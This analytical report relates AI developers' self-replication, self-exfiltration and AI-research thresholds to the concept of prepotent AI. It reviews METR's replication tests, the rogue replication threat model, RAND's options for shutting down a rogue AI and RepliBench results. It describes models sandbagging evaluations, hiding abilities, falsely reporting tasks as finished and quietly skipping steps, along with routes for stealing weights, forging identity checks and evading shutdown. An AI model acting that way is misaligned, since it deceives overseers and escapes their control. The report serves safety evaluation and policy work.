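# Autonomy and self-replication thresholds in AI safety frameworks as tests for prepotent AI

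## Prepotence, and what a safety threshold is

An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and people could neither stop nor reverse the change. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) introduced the term so that researchers could discuss AI and human extinction without assuming that machines will match human intelligence. It is a research agenda and offers no test for prepotence. In 2023, companies building the most capable AI models began publishing safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities a company looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them.

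Several of those abilities are close to prepotence. Between them, AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, check whether a model can obtain computing power and run more copies of itself on it without human help (autonomous replication). They also check whether a model can move its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, out of its developer's control (self-exfiltration), and try to find out how much AI speeds up AI research.

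No one can measure prepotence directly without deploying the system, so a test can at best serve as a proxy. The frameworks do not use the word "prepotent", and neither the companies nor Critch and Krueger present these tests as tests for it. Reading them that way is this report's interpretation.

### The two clauses of the definition

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions. The impact clause requires effects at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The unstoppability clause requires that no group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that it should end. Changing the character of the transformation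 does not count as stopping it, so a system can be prepotent even if people could make its effects less harmful.

The condition about agreement excludes many harmful processes that continue because the people who could end them disagree or profit from them. Countries go on producing carbon emissions, for example, because each follows its own economic incentives, but a humanity in full agreement could cut them sharply. An AI system that people could switch off but did not, because too many businesses relied on it, would also fail to meet the unstoppability clause. The clause depends on whether humanity could stop a system if everyone agreed to, so a system can be dangerous in practice without meeting it. Real governments are slow and divided, and could lose control of a system that a united humanity could still shut down.

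Prepotent AI is also not harmful by definition. Critch and Krueger use a separate category, misaligned prepotent AI, for systems whose deployment would leave humans unable to survive. They think a prepotent AI could easily fall into this category. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can already work under the sea and on Mars, so most large changes to the planet would kill people unless someone took care to prevent it. They leave open how much care would be enough.

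### How it differs from transformative AI and superintelligence

The impact clause resembles an earlier definition. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effects. AI that could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment in 2016, at similar cost, would probably qualify, but so might a system that only sped up one important branch of science or made mass surveillance cheap. Critch and Krueger treat prepotent AI as the subset of transformative AI that people could not stop after its deployment.

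A later paper, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that "practically irreversible change" in the course of human life is core to what "transformative" means. If so, transformative AI already partly meets the second clause. But practical irreversibility is a weaker condition. Electrification is arguably irreversible in practice, because hardly anyone wants to undo it and no one could organise the attempt, yet humanity could turn electricity off if everyone wanted to live without it.

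The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence by ability, as an intellect that far surpasses humans in practically every field, whereas prepotence is defined by consequences. Critch and Krueger avoid superintelligence as a starting point, partly because an AI technology could be dangerous with only some of those abilities. They also note that Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable seems to assume something close to a rational agent. Part of his argument is the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. Critch and Krueger prefer to look for specific sets of abilities that would be enough for prepotence by themselves. This makes their concept usable alongside safety tests, which measure specific abilities.

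They define an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units or their makers cooperate. The definition doesn't require an agent with goals. In one of their scenarios, autonomous corporations, which run without people, spread from finance and manufacturing into mining, oil and forestry. If such firms could sustain and expand an economy with no human workers or customers, people would lose the bargaining power that trade gives them. The machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent, even though no single person or institution was responsible for deploying it.

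In a smaller example, one group deploys a system that manages machine-learning development online but lacks a key cognitive ability. Around the same time, a second group releases an open-source algorithm, and the first group's system discovers it and gains the missing ability. Each group could have tested its own product thoroughly and found nothing alarming. Safety frameworks mostly cover a single company and its own models, so they largely miss cases like these.

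### Three abilities that could make AI prepotent

Critch and Krueger give three examples of types of ability that might be enough for prepotence. One is technological autonomy, which they define as the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals in independent research and engineering. Such a system might build other prepotent systems, if whatever sets its priorities led it to do so. It might also become prepotent through its own industrial growth, which people could not contend with, just as animals cannot contend with ours.

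The closest match to technological autonomy in the safety frameworks is a threshold for AI research acceleration, the speeding up of AI progress by using AI in research and development. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have one. The match is partial because AI research is a single field, much of it done on computers, whereas technological autonomy extends to factories, laboratories and mines. The threshold is still relevant because of what faster research might produce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats automated AI research as a risk that has no single path to harm and could worsen other risks, such as loss of control.

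Replication speed, the next ability on Critch and Krueger's list, is an AI system's ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's physical resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene. They compare it to a virus that destroys a large animal. The virus is not more intelligent than its host in any natural sense, but it only has to solve the narrow problem of getting past the immune system. Tests of autonomous replication are relevant to this ability, but they usually establish whether a model can carry out the steps of copying itself. Critch and Krueger's condition also depends on whether the copies multiply faster than people can respond, and it covers physical resources as well as computing power. A model that can start one copy of itself on a rented server has shown the beginning of this ability.

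Social acumen is the capacity to manipulate nations into ceding control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust as a precedent, because one man's words did much to bring it about. This ability falls outside the autonomy thresholds, and the rules and frameworks that address it generally do so under another heading. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Georgetown University's CSET summarises it, lists harmful manipulation and loss of control separately among the four risks that providers must always assess. Google DeepMind's framework puts harmful manipulation under misuse, according to a table of company frameworks in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Emirati company G42 is an exception in the same table, because its framework pairs autonomous operation with advanced manipulation. Under the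 other frameworks, a model could pass every replication and research test without anyone learning much about its social acumen.

### Prepotence that nobody notices

Critch and Krueger think one way a catastrophe could begin is through unrecognised prepotence, where a development team deploys a system without realising that it is prepotent or will become so. The system may already be prepotent at release, and the team either never checked or checked badly. Or it may become prepotent later, and the team lacks the information to predict this, ignores it or draws the wrong conclusion from it. They consider both cases especially dangerous because the team will have designed its safety measures for a weaker system than the one it has.

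If a system becomes prepotent while already in use, they count that moment as a deployment of prepotent AI, because people lose control from then on just as they would if the system had been prepotent on its first day. The system may change, for instance by learning or by gaining access to new tools. It may also stay the same while people grow weaker, for instance because a war destroys the resources or coordination they would have needed to contain it. Prepotence therefore depends on both the technology and the humanity around it, but a laboratory test examines only the technology, as it is on the day of the test.

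Critch and Krueger also foresaw that a system's behaviour might hide its abilities. Developers who discard systems with visibly dangerous skills could unintentionally select for systems whose dangerous skills are hidden. A system capable of social reasoning and planning might also learn to work around measures that block its objective. Neither case requires attributing intentions to the machine. The idea that systems might hide their abilities was speculative in 2020 but now has some experimental support. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

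### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish them and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate mitigation. California's SB 53 now requires large developers of frontier models to write, implement and publish a framework, according to the bill's digest on the CalMatters website.

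Most frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must strengthen its safeguards or carry out a new risk assessment. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anterola and colleagues, who cite that count, complain that the thresholds differ widely and that companies often rely on internal tests, so outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. They also distinguish thresholds based on what a model can do from those based on the harm that would follow. In cybersecurity, for example, a model could reach OpenAI's "High" level, which describes abilities, without reaching Google DeepMind's, which requires additional expected harm at severe scale. Most of the tests that might indicate prepotence measure ability,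 although prepotence is defined by outcome.

A threshold takes effect through an if-then commitment, which *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) illustrates with an example. The tripwire is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company commits to deploying a model with that ability only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and to storing it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. If the company cannot meet those conditions, it will neither deploy the model nor keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing development once there are signs that the tripwire is near.

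Testing for the tripwire itself is often impractical, because nobody can run a trial in which volunteers build real weapons, so developers mostly use easier tasks. A model that fails an easier task very likely cannot do the hard one, but passing doesn't show that it can. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the stronger safeguards apply when tests suggest the ability is close, before it is plainly there. Several developers did something similar in 2025, adding safeguards as a precaution when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

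The buffer is essential when the danger is prepotence. Every if-then commitment works only if the developer can still act when its condition is met. If a prepotent system were already in use, no response could halt the transformation, so a useful tripwire has to trip well before a system becomes prepotent.

### What a test result means

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full ability. A model may fail a task with a plain prompt but complete it with better instructions, more training, software tools or more computing time. The EU Code requires testers to use methods at least as good as the state of the art and to minimise under-elicitation, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes. Failure after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks an ability. Success can also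 mislead if the model has memorised similar tasks from its training data.

Even a perfect measurement of a model's abilities would not show whether it tends to use them, which researchers call its propensity. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions that must all be present for people to lose control of an AI system: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment setting that gives the system the opportunity. For example, a model with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A harmful propensity could arise by accident in training, or a person could instruct the model to undermine control. A record of good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of safety once someone else has the weights and can retrain the model.

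Loss of control is the closest concept in official documents to the unstoppability clause. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) traces the term through SB 53, which includes it among the critical safety incidents that developers must report, and the EU Code, which classes it as a systemic risk. The term is looser than unstoppability, since Bengio and colleagues apply it where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible", and *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) where it would be "highly difficult or impossible". Only the impossible cases could satisfy Critch and Krueger's unstoppability clause, and a prepotent system's effects must also be vast enough to satisfy their other clause. For example, a single stray copy of a model that nobody can find is out of control without being prepotent.

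Each threshold, test and incident should therefore be judged on whether it bears on impact, whether it bears on people's ability to stop the system, and whether it would give them warning in time. Evidence on impact would show how large a change the measured ability could bring about, which a score on a set of tasks rarely shows by itself. Whether people could stop the system depends as much on their behaviour as on the model's. It matters how quickly they would notice, what they could switch off, and whether the system could recover.

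Leading indicators appear before a model crosses a threshold, such as when it has mastered some but not all of the steps of replication. Lagging indicators appear only afterwards. For example, Anterola and colleagues would detect automated AI research by checking whether AI progress has departed from its earlier trend, but by the time the data show this, the acceleration is already under way.

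## METR's replication scenario: when could a spreading AI not be shut down?

A model that can copy itself onto new machines meets the unstoppability clause only if people cannot shut down the copies, however hard they try. In 2023, METR began by testing whether models could copy themselves. Its later work and a study of emergency measures by the research institute RAND deal with shutting the copies down.

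### The 2023 tests

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, formerly ARC Evals, set out to measure how far language models were from surviving on their own. They called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" and divided it into four parts. A system has to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its weights and supporting software on new machines; and notice when a plan is failing and switch to another.

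Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list because they wanted the threshold to limit risk even if someone had already stolen or leaked the weights. A thief could give a model its own weights and retrain it to use them. Their underlying worry was that nobody can put firm limits on a system once many copies of it are running outside human control. An assessor would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years, including training better successors.

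The team built four simple agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Each combined a language model with scaffolding, a program that carries out the actions the model chooses and reports the results back. Three could delegate parts of a task to new instances of themselves. Every agent attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The easiest task was to find a password in a file system. Harder ones included installing an open-source model on a rented server, writing a script to restart the agent after a crash, and carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

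Human overseers checked any action that would affect the outside world and sometimes simulated its result. When a model refused a task, the overseers rewrote the refusal as an agreement and let the run continue, because they wanted to measure ability rather than willingness.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, all on four of the easier tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. On the harder tasks, the agents often made plausible plans but failed to carry them out. One agent prepared its phishing email by researching a different person with the same name as the target. Another, told to make its own program restart after a crash, tried to test its work with a command that would have shut the agent down if its program had really been running on that machine.

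Kinniment and colleagues had chosen tasks that they thought were easier than replicating in the real world, so they concluded from the agents' failures that these agents were far from the threshold. They did not extend the conclusion to the next generation of models, or to the same models with better scaffolding or further training. Their results gave some support for this caution, because the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it in between to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate.

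These results are now out of date as measurements of AI. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which models did this, and the UK AI Security Institute has since built RepliBench, a set of tests for the separate parts of replication. Better models would not fix another limitation of the design, which is that the agents faced no opposition apart from occasional website security checks. No cloud provider closed their accounts, and no police force was looking for them. Even a perfect score would have shown only that a model could spread when nobody was trying to stop it, which is little evidence that it would meet the unstoppability clause.

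### How a model would spread

In November 2024, METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes. It describes a scenario in which a model gets loose, acquires money and computing power, multiplies and avoids being shut down.

A model could get loose if someone steals or leaks its weights, if its developer publishes them, or if the model copies them out itself (self-exfiltration). Anyone with access can easily copy the weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts those of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He rates the release of autonomous models as "almost impossible" to reverse. This is a judgement rather than a calculated result, and it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued for halting the development of advanced AI. A person might also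 set a model loose deliberately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes fewer barriers to this than to a model acting on its own initiative.

After escaping, the copies need an income, which could come from legitimate online work or from crime. They may find it harder to rent chips than to get the money, because police have never eliminated online fraud, while companies that rent out large numbers of chips can check who their customers are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong identity checks for cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work platforms to slow a rogue AI's spread. Copies could avoid paying by running on hacked computers, but the owners might notice.

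METR's marker for a large rogue population is about 10,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips used to train and run AI models. Growth to that size might also change the population's makeup. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), copies that hide better or earn more would come to outnumber the others, as in natural selection. But a larger population also does more things that people can notice.

How hard the copies are to shut down depends largely on where they run. In the optimistic case in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, they have reached only a few data centres, and the authorities can trace them to particular machines and switch those off. Copies scattered across personal computers would be much harder to remove. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also points out that no single body has legal authority over all the organisations whose machines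 the copies would run on, so no one could enforce a shutdown everywhere. The universal agreement that the unstoppability clause assumes would remove this legal obstacle.

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. This does not show that the scenario is likely, because a series of obstacles can make an outcome improbable even if none of them is decisive. The three also disagreed about how much weight the threat deserved.

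METR then gave the threshold lower priority, with good reason. Rogue copies would compete with AI systems that companies and governments control, which run on far more hardware. Barnett estimates that training one frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so METR's large population would have about as much computing power as the smallest of those training runs. A model able to survive while evading shutdown would probably also be dangerous in easier ways, by helping criminals or by speeding up research at the company that made it. In a rogue deployment inside that company, agents would run on its machines without permission and would not need to raise any money.

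When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it still treated rogue replication as one of two precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover, along with AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. Its definition of rogue replication now required a system to be able to acquire and maintain the resources it needs to operate independently of humans, and to prevent people from shutting it down. The 2023 tests had not included anyone trying to shut the system down.

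METR assessed this using the model's time horizon rather than by staging an escape. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this was 2 hours 42 minutes, and METR's worst-case projection for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR considered horizons below 20 hours too short for rogue replication. An agent hiding from law enforcement and fraud investigators must carry out complex operations very reliably, and agents had generally done worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks.

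That argument covered only six months. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, citing METR's figures for 2026, gives a doubling time of roughly four months for the time horizon. At that pace, a model starting from 2 hours 42 minutes passes 20 hours in just under a year. Passing 20 hours would not show that a model can survive while evading shutdown, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimates that this requires a time horizon of weeks. But developers can no longer rely on short time horizons to rule the scenario out.

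### What 10,000 chips would cost

A rough calculation, this report's own, shows how big an enterprise METR's marker describes. Suppose that an H100 rents for 2.50 dollars an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual bill is:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 2.50 dollars = 219 million dollars

Recent prices are somewhat higher. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals was at 2.74 dollars an hour and the median advertised price was 3.53 dollars, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the bill would be about 240 million and 309 million dollars respectively. H100 rents had also risen 35 per cent since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so a rogue population would be competing with many legitimate customers.

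An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a terabyte of weights needs at least 13 of them. At 2.50 dollars per chip per hour, each copy must earn 780 dollars a day to cover the cost of renting its chips. Ten thousand chips would hold about 770 such copies, though each copy could work on many tasks at once, and a smaller or compressed model would be cheaper to run.

An operation of this size would resemble a medium-sized company or a very successful criminal gang. It could do a great deal of harm, but its effects would be far smaller than those of the agricultural revolution. To satisfy the impact clause, the population would have to grow far beyond METR's marker or use its computing power for something much more consequential than covering its own costs. Kinniment and colleagues gave the design of biological weapons as one possible use.

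### Copies added and copies removed

Whether a population lasts depends on how quickly copies appear and how quickly people remove them. Let *a* be the number of new copies that each existing copy starts in a month, on average, and *r* the share of existing copies that people shut down in a month. If *N* copies are running now, the number running a month later is:

*N* × (1 + *a* − *r*)

The population grows when *a* is larger than *r* and shrinks when it is smaller. Suppose, in another example invented for this report, that 1,000 copies are running and *a* is 0.3. If people remove a fifth of the copies each month, the population grows by 10 per cent a month and exceeds 3,100 after a year. If they remove two fifths, it shrinks by 10 per cent a month, to about 280 after a year. The model is the same in both cases and would get the same score on any test of replication.

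Capability tests give information about only the part of *a* that depends on the model's skill. *a* also depends on chip prices and on how carefully cloud companies check their customers. The removal rate, *r*, depends on how soon people notice the copies, whether they can trace them, and who has the authority to switch the machines off. It also depends partly on the model, because a more capable one may hide better. The unstoppability clause concerns whether *a* would still exceed *r* if everyone on Earth were trying to lower *a* and raise *r*, and no one has measured anything like that.

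In practice, both rates would fall over time. People would find the careless copies first, which would lower *r* because the survivors would be harder to find. The copies would also run short of chips to rent or people to defraud, which would lower *a*. Even if people removed copies faster than new ones appeared, eliminating them all could take years. At a net loss of 10 per cent a month, 1,000 copies would take about five and a half years to fall below one.

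Destroying many copies at once may not be enough either. If people destroyed 99 per cent of the 1,000 copies in a day and then stopped, the ten remaining copies could grow back to 1,000 in about four years at 10 per cent a month, or in less than seven months if they doubled every month.

### RAND's options for stopping a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures for RAND: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue AI. He chose them because the United States could conceivably use them on its own, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The rogue AI he considered is far more formidable than 770 copies on rented chips. It has spread around the world or soon will, threatens humanity with imminent catastrophe,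 and may be able to keep running without human maintainers.

A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. The pulse is strong enough to be useful over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Vermeer doubts that this would work. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded by their construction. Power grids are more vulnerable, but damaging them would hurt people as well as the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or backups, the attack could leave humanity less able to fight it. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

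Shutting down the internet would keep copies from spreading to new machines and coordinating with one another. Vermeer considered three ways to attempt it.

| Target | What a shutdown would require | How an AI might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The system that directs traffic between networks | Simultaneous control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably outside the United States | By setting up routes through smaller or private networks |
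| The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Control of the 12 organisations that run its root servers, nine of them based in the United States | By using the numerical addresses directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people disconnecting cables at hundreds of sites around the world | By using satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

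Vermeer thinks the domain name system may be the most feasible target, but it exists for human convenience, and a capable AI might barely need it. Stored records would also keep most lookups working for about a day after an attack. Attacking the physical connections would do more lasting damage. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but not all of it.

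Any of these shutdowns would seriously harm society, because finance, public safety, traffic control, industrial machinery and armed forces all rely on the internet. The shutdowns also would not remove any copies. In the example above, they lower *a* and leave *r* unchanged, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

The two kinds of AI tool Vermeer describes would do less damage to infrastructure. "Digital vermin" would spread from machine to machine, using up computing power and leaving less for the rogue AI. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete copies of the rogue AI, and is the only one of his options that could keep the removal rate high for months. It could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to take whatever hardware it could find. But an AI capable of defeating the rogue AI might need so much independence that people could not control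 it either. Neither tool exists, and Vermeer calls both speculative, although he rates them as more likely to be effective than the other options.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against a rogue AI that has already spread around the world, and that prevention is therefore essential. This does not show that such an AI would be unstoppable in Critch and Krueger's sense, because Vermeer looked at what one government could do alone and in a hurry. Some of the obstacles he found, such as foreign network operators who refuse to cooperate and nuclear powers who retaliate, would disappear if everyone agreed to act, but shielded buildings and alternative routes would remain.

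A united humanity would also have options that Vermeer deliberately left out, such as cutting the power to data centres. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so this could shut down much of it. But a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a handful, so people would also have to find small clusters, including any that governments or smugglers had hidden.

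Gruetzemacher, who also peer-reviewed the RAND paper, describes a series of escalating responses in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The mildest isolate particular systems and increase monitoring. More severe ones shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and the most extreme shut down power supplies and factories. He distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. If people contain a hostile system but restore normal service without neutralising it, the threat can return, because the system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices.

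Containment could therefore last only as long as people were willing to go without the machines, networks or electricity they had switched off. An AI that humanity could stop only by giving up electricity would still count as stoppable, but in practice people might not be willing to stop it. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power could affect the life support of billions of people, and leaders who expected this might hesitate until it was too late. He recommends preparing food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power, partly because governments would then be more willing to order a shutdown.

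## RepliBench: the UK government's test of the parts of self-replication

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, which contains 86 tasks, compared with 12 in METR's 2023 experiment. The tasks are grouped into 20 families, each testing similar skills, often at several levels of difficulty. Each task covers only one part of the replication process, which runs from leaving the model's developer to surviving on rented machines. The institute uses the results to judge how close models are to replicating.

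Some of the institute's web pages give the number as 201 instead of 20, almost certainly because a footnote mark ran into the 20. The website's abstract for *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, lists "201 novel task families consisting of 86 individual tasks", and an older summary gives "201 tasks". 201 families cannot contain only 86 tasks, and the abstract later gives results out of 20. The institute's announcement also gives two different task counts, 65 in its text and 86 in a caption.

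### Splitting replication into parts

Engineers use fault tree analysis to work out how a complicated system could fail. They start with the failure, such as an aircraft losing all its electrical power, and ask what would have to happen to cause it. Some causes must occur together. If the aircraft has two generators, for example, both must stop. Others are alternatives, such as a broken part or a lack of fuel, either of which could stop a generator. The engineers keep splitting each cause into smaller ones until they reach events that they can study separately.

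The UK AI Security Institute adapted this method by putting successful replication at the top of the tree, where engineers would put a failure. Below it are four abilities, all of which a model would need:

- obtaining its own weights from the systems where its developer keeps them;
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- replicating onto that computing power, by installing and starting a working copy;
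- persisting there, by keeping access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods.

The institute then divided each ability into narrower skills until it had something it could test, which produced the 20 families.

Unlike METR's 2023 tests, RepliBench covers escape from the developer. Escape has a separate score, which a reader can ignore if a model has already leaked or its developer has published it. An agent could also replicate without copying its weights, by copying only its scaffolding and having the copies call the original model over the internet. Such copies would be much easier to stop, because the developer could cut them all off at once.

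If a model cannot do something that every route to replication in the tree requires, it cannot replicate. A developer could use this in an inability-based safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a certain kind of harm. The tree does not support the opposite argument, that a model able to do all the parts could put them together, and the institute does not make it.

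Even an argument from inability depends on how completely the tree covers the routes to self-replication. A model that cannot pass an identity check might pay a person to pass it, or avoid the check by running on hacked computers. If the tree leaves out such a route, a model that fails one branch may still be able to replicate.

### What the tasks ask, and what they simplify

In one family of tasks on obtaining resources, the model has to open an account with Amazon Web Services, a company that rents out computing power, and complete simulated email and text message verification. In another, it has to fool a simple version of a know-your-customer check, the procedure banks and other businesses use to confirm who their customers are, by producing a selfie and a matching photograph of a forged identity card. The institute used simulated payment processors and cloud companies instead of real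 ones wherever possible.

RepliBench tests whether a model can obtain weights by having it move a set of weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, such as encryption. These weights stand in for the model's own, which stay with its developer during the test. A real theft from a leading developer would also require sending around a terabyte of data without anyone noticing the traffic.

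The replication task comes closest to testing the whole process of self-replication. A model must install a set of weights and an agent program on another machine in a network, and the copy must then do the same on a further machine. This "recursive" test is informative because replication stops if the copy cannot make more copies. However, the test provides the machines, so the model does not have to find or pay for them.

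To test persistence, the institute has the model build a command-and-control system, which is software that lets one operator direct many machines remotely. Criminals use such systems to run networks of hacked computers. The institute gives the model a fixed specification, so the model does not need to work out what would help it survive. It also does not have to survive, because building the system completes the task.

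The institute runs all the tasks in a sandbox, an isolated environment where nothing the model does can affect outside systems. This is sensible, but it also removes many obstacles to replication, such as suspicious customer-service staff, unpaid bills and websites that change without warning.

### The April 2025 results

The institute reported its main results as pass@10 scores. Pass@10 is the probability that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The best of the five models that Black and colleagues tested was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest variant in each family, it did so on nine. (The announcement mentions seven models and charts the best five.)

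A pass@10 score above 50 per cent is easier to get than it sounds. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

Setting this to 0.5 gives *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 0.067, so a model needs only about a 7 per cent chance of success per attempt to meet the threshold.

Whether this is too generous depends on what happens after a failure. A model that fails to start a rented server can try again, but one that fails to steal weights may set off an alarm. Suppose it has a 7 per cent chance of stealing them on each attempt, and after each failure there is a one-in-five chance that someone notices and locks it out. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is about 26 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if nobody would notice. However, a popular model runs in a vast number of sessions at once, and if even a small share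 of them attempted the same theft, one success could be enough.

Models did best on tasks with a clear interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose machines of a suitable size and send cryptocurrency. They could also write programs that spread themselves and move model weights past simple security. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

Every model failed the know-your-customer check. Some tried to draw an identity card from scratch with a basic graphics library, but the results were far too crude to fool anyone. Others used an image generator or combined the two methods. The UK AI Security Institute expected newer models to do substantially better, because image generation had improved since it ran the tests. The models also struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

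Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in the remaining areas or had human help. For example, a single accomplice with a real passport would remove the one obstacle that no model could overcome.

Some failures had causes other than a lack of ability. The institute saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, stop early despite instructions not to, or skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. Testers can override an open refusal, as METR did in 2023, but a model that quietly skips a step is harder to correct. To the extent that these behaviors caused failures, the scores understate what the models could do.

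### The scores since then

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered a longer period, using 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60 per cent. The institute does not name the models. The 11 families cover all four abilities, but these success rates are not for the full suite.

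This 60 per cent is an average success rate over ten attempts at each task, as the appendix to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains. It should not be compared with the 50 per cent in the April results, which used pass@10 scores. Converting one measure into the other requires the results for each task. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success on every task would have a pass@10 score of nearly 100 per cent. A model that always succeeded on six tasks in ten and always failed on the other four would have the same average success rate, but a pass@10 score of 60 per cent.

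The institute also reported the highest score in each of the four areas for the third quarter of 2025. The table shows these scores alongside the institute's findings from April.

| Ability | What models could do in April 2025 | Highest average score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get past simple security, but not reliably past more realistic defences | 80% |
| Obtaining resources | Rent servers and send cryptocurrency, but not pass an identity check | 84% |
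| Replicating onto computing power | Write programs that spread themselves, but not reliably set up copies of an agent | 46% |
| Persisting | Do some of the tasks, but not build robust, lasting deployments | 70% |

The institute says models do best at the early stages and struggle with the later ones. The 46 per cent score for replication fits that summary better than the 70 per cent for persistence, which is not far below the score for obtaining weights. A high persistence score also means less than the name suggests, because in a task like the command-and-control one, a model gets credit for building infrastructure regardless of how long it lasts.

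These are the newest RepliBench scores the UK AI Security Institute has published. Its blog listed no later ones up to 26 October 2026, although it published many other evaluations that year. The scores are therefore more than a year old, and several newer generations have replaced the models tested.

Today's models would almost certainly score higher. The institute reported in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months, and that the pace had increased. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. In separate experiments on copying a model from one computer to another, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. These results are not RepliBench scores, but they make the 2025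 scores a poor basis for claiming that a new model cannot replicate.

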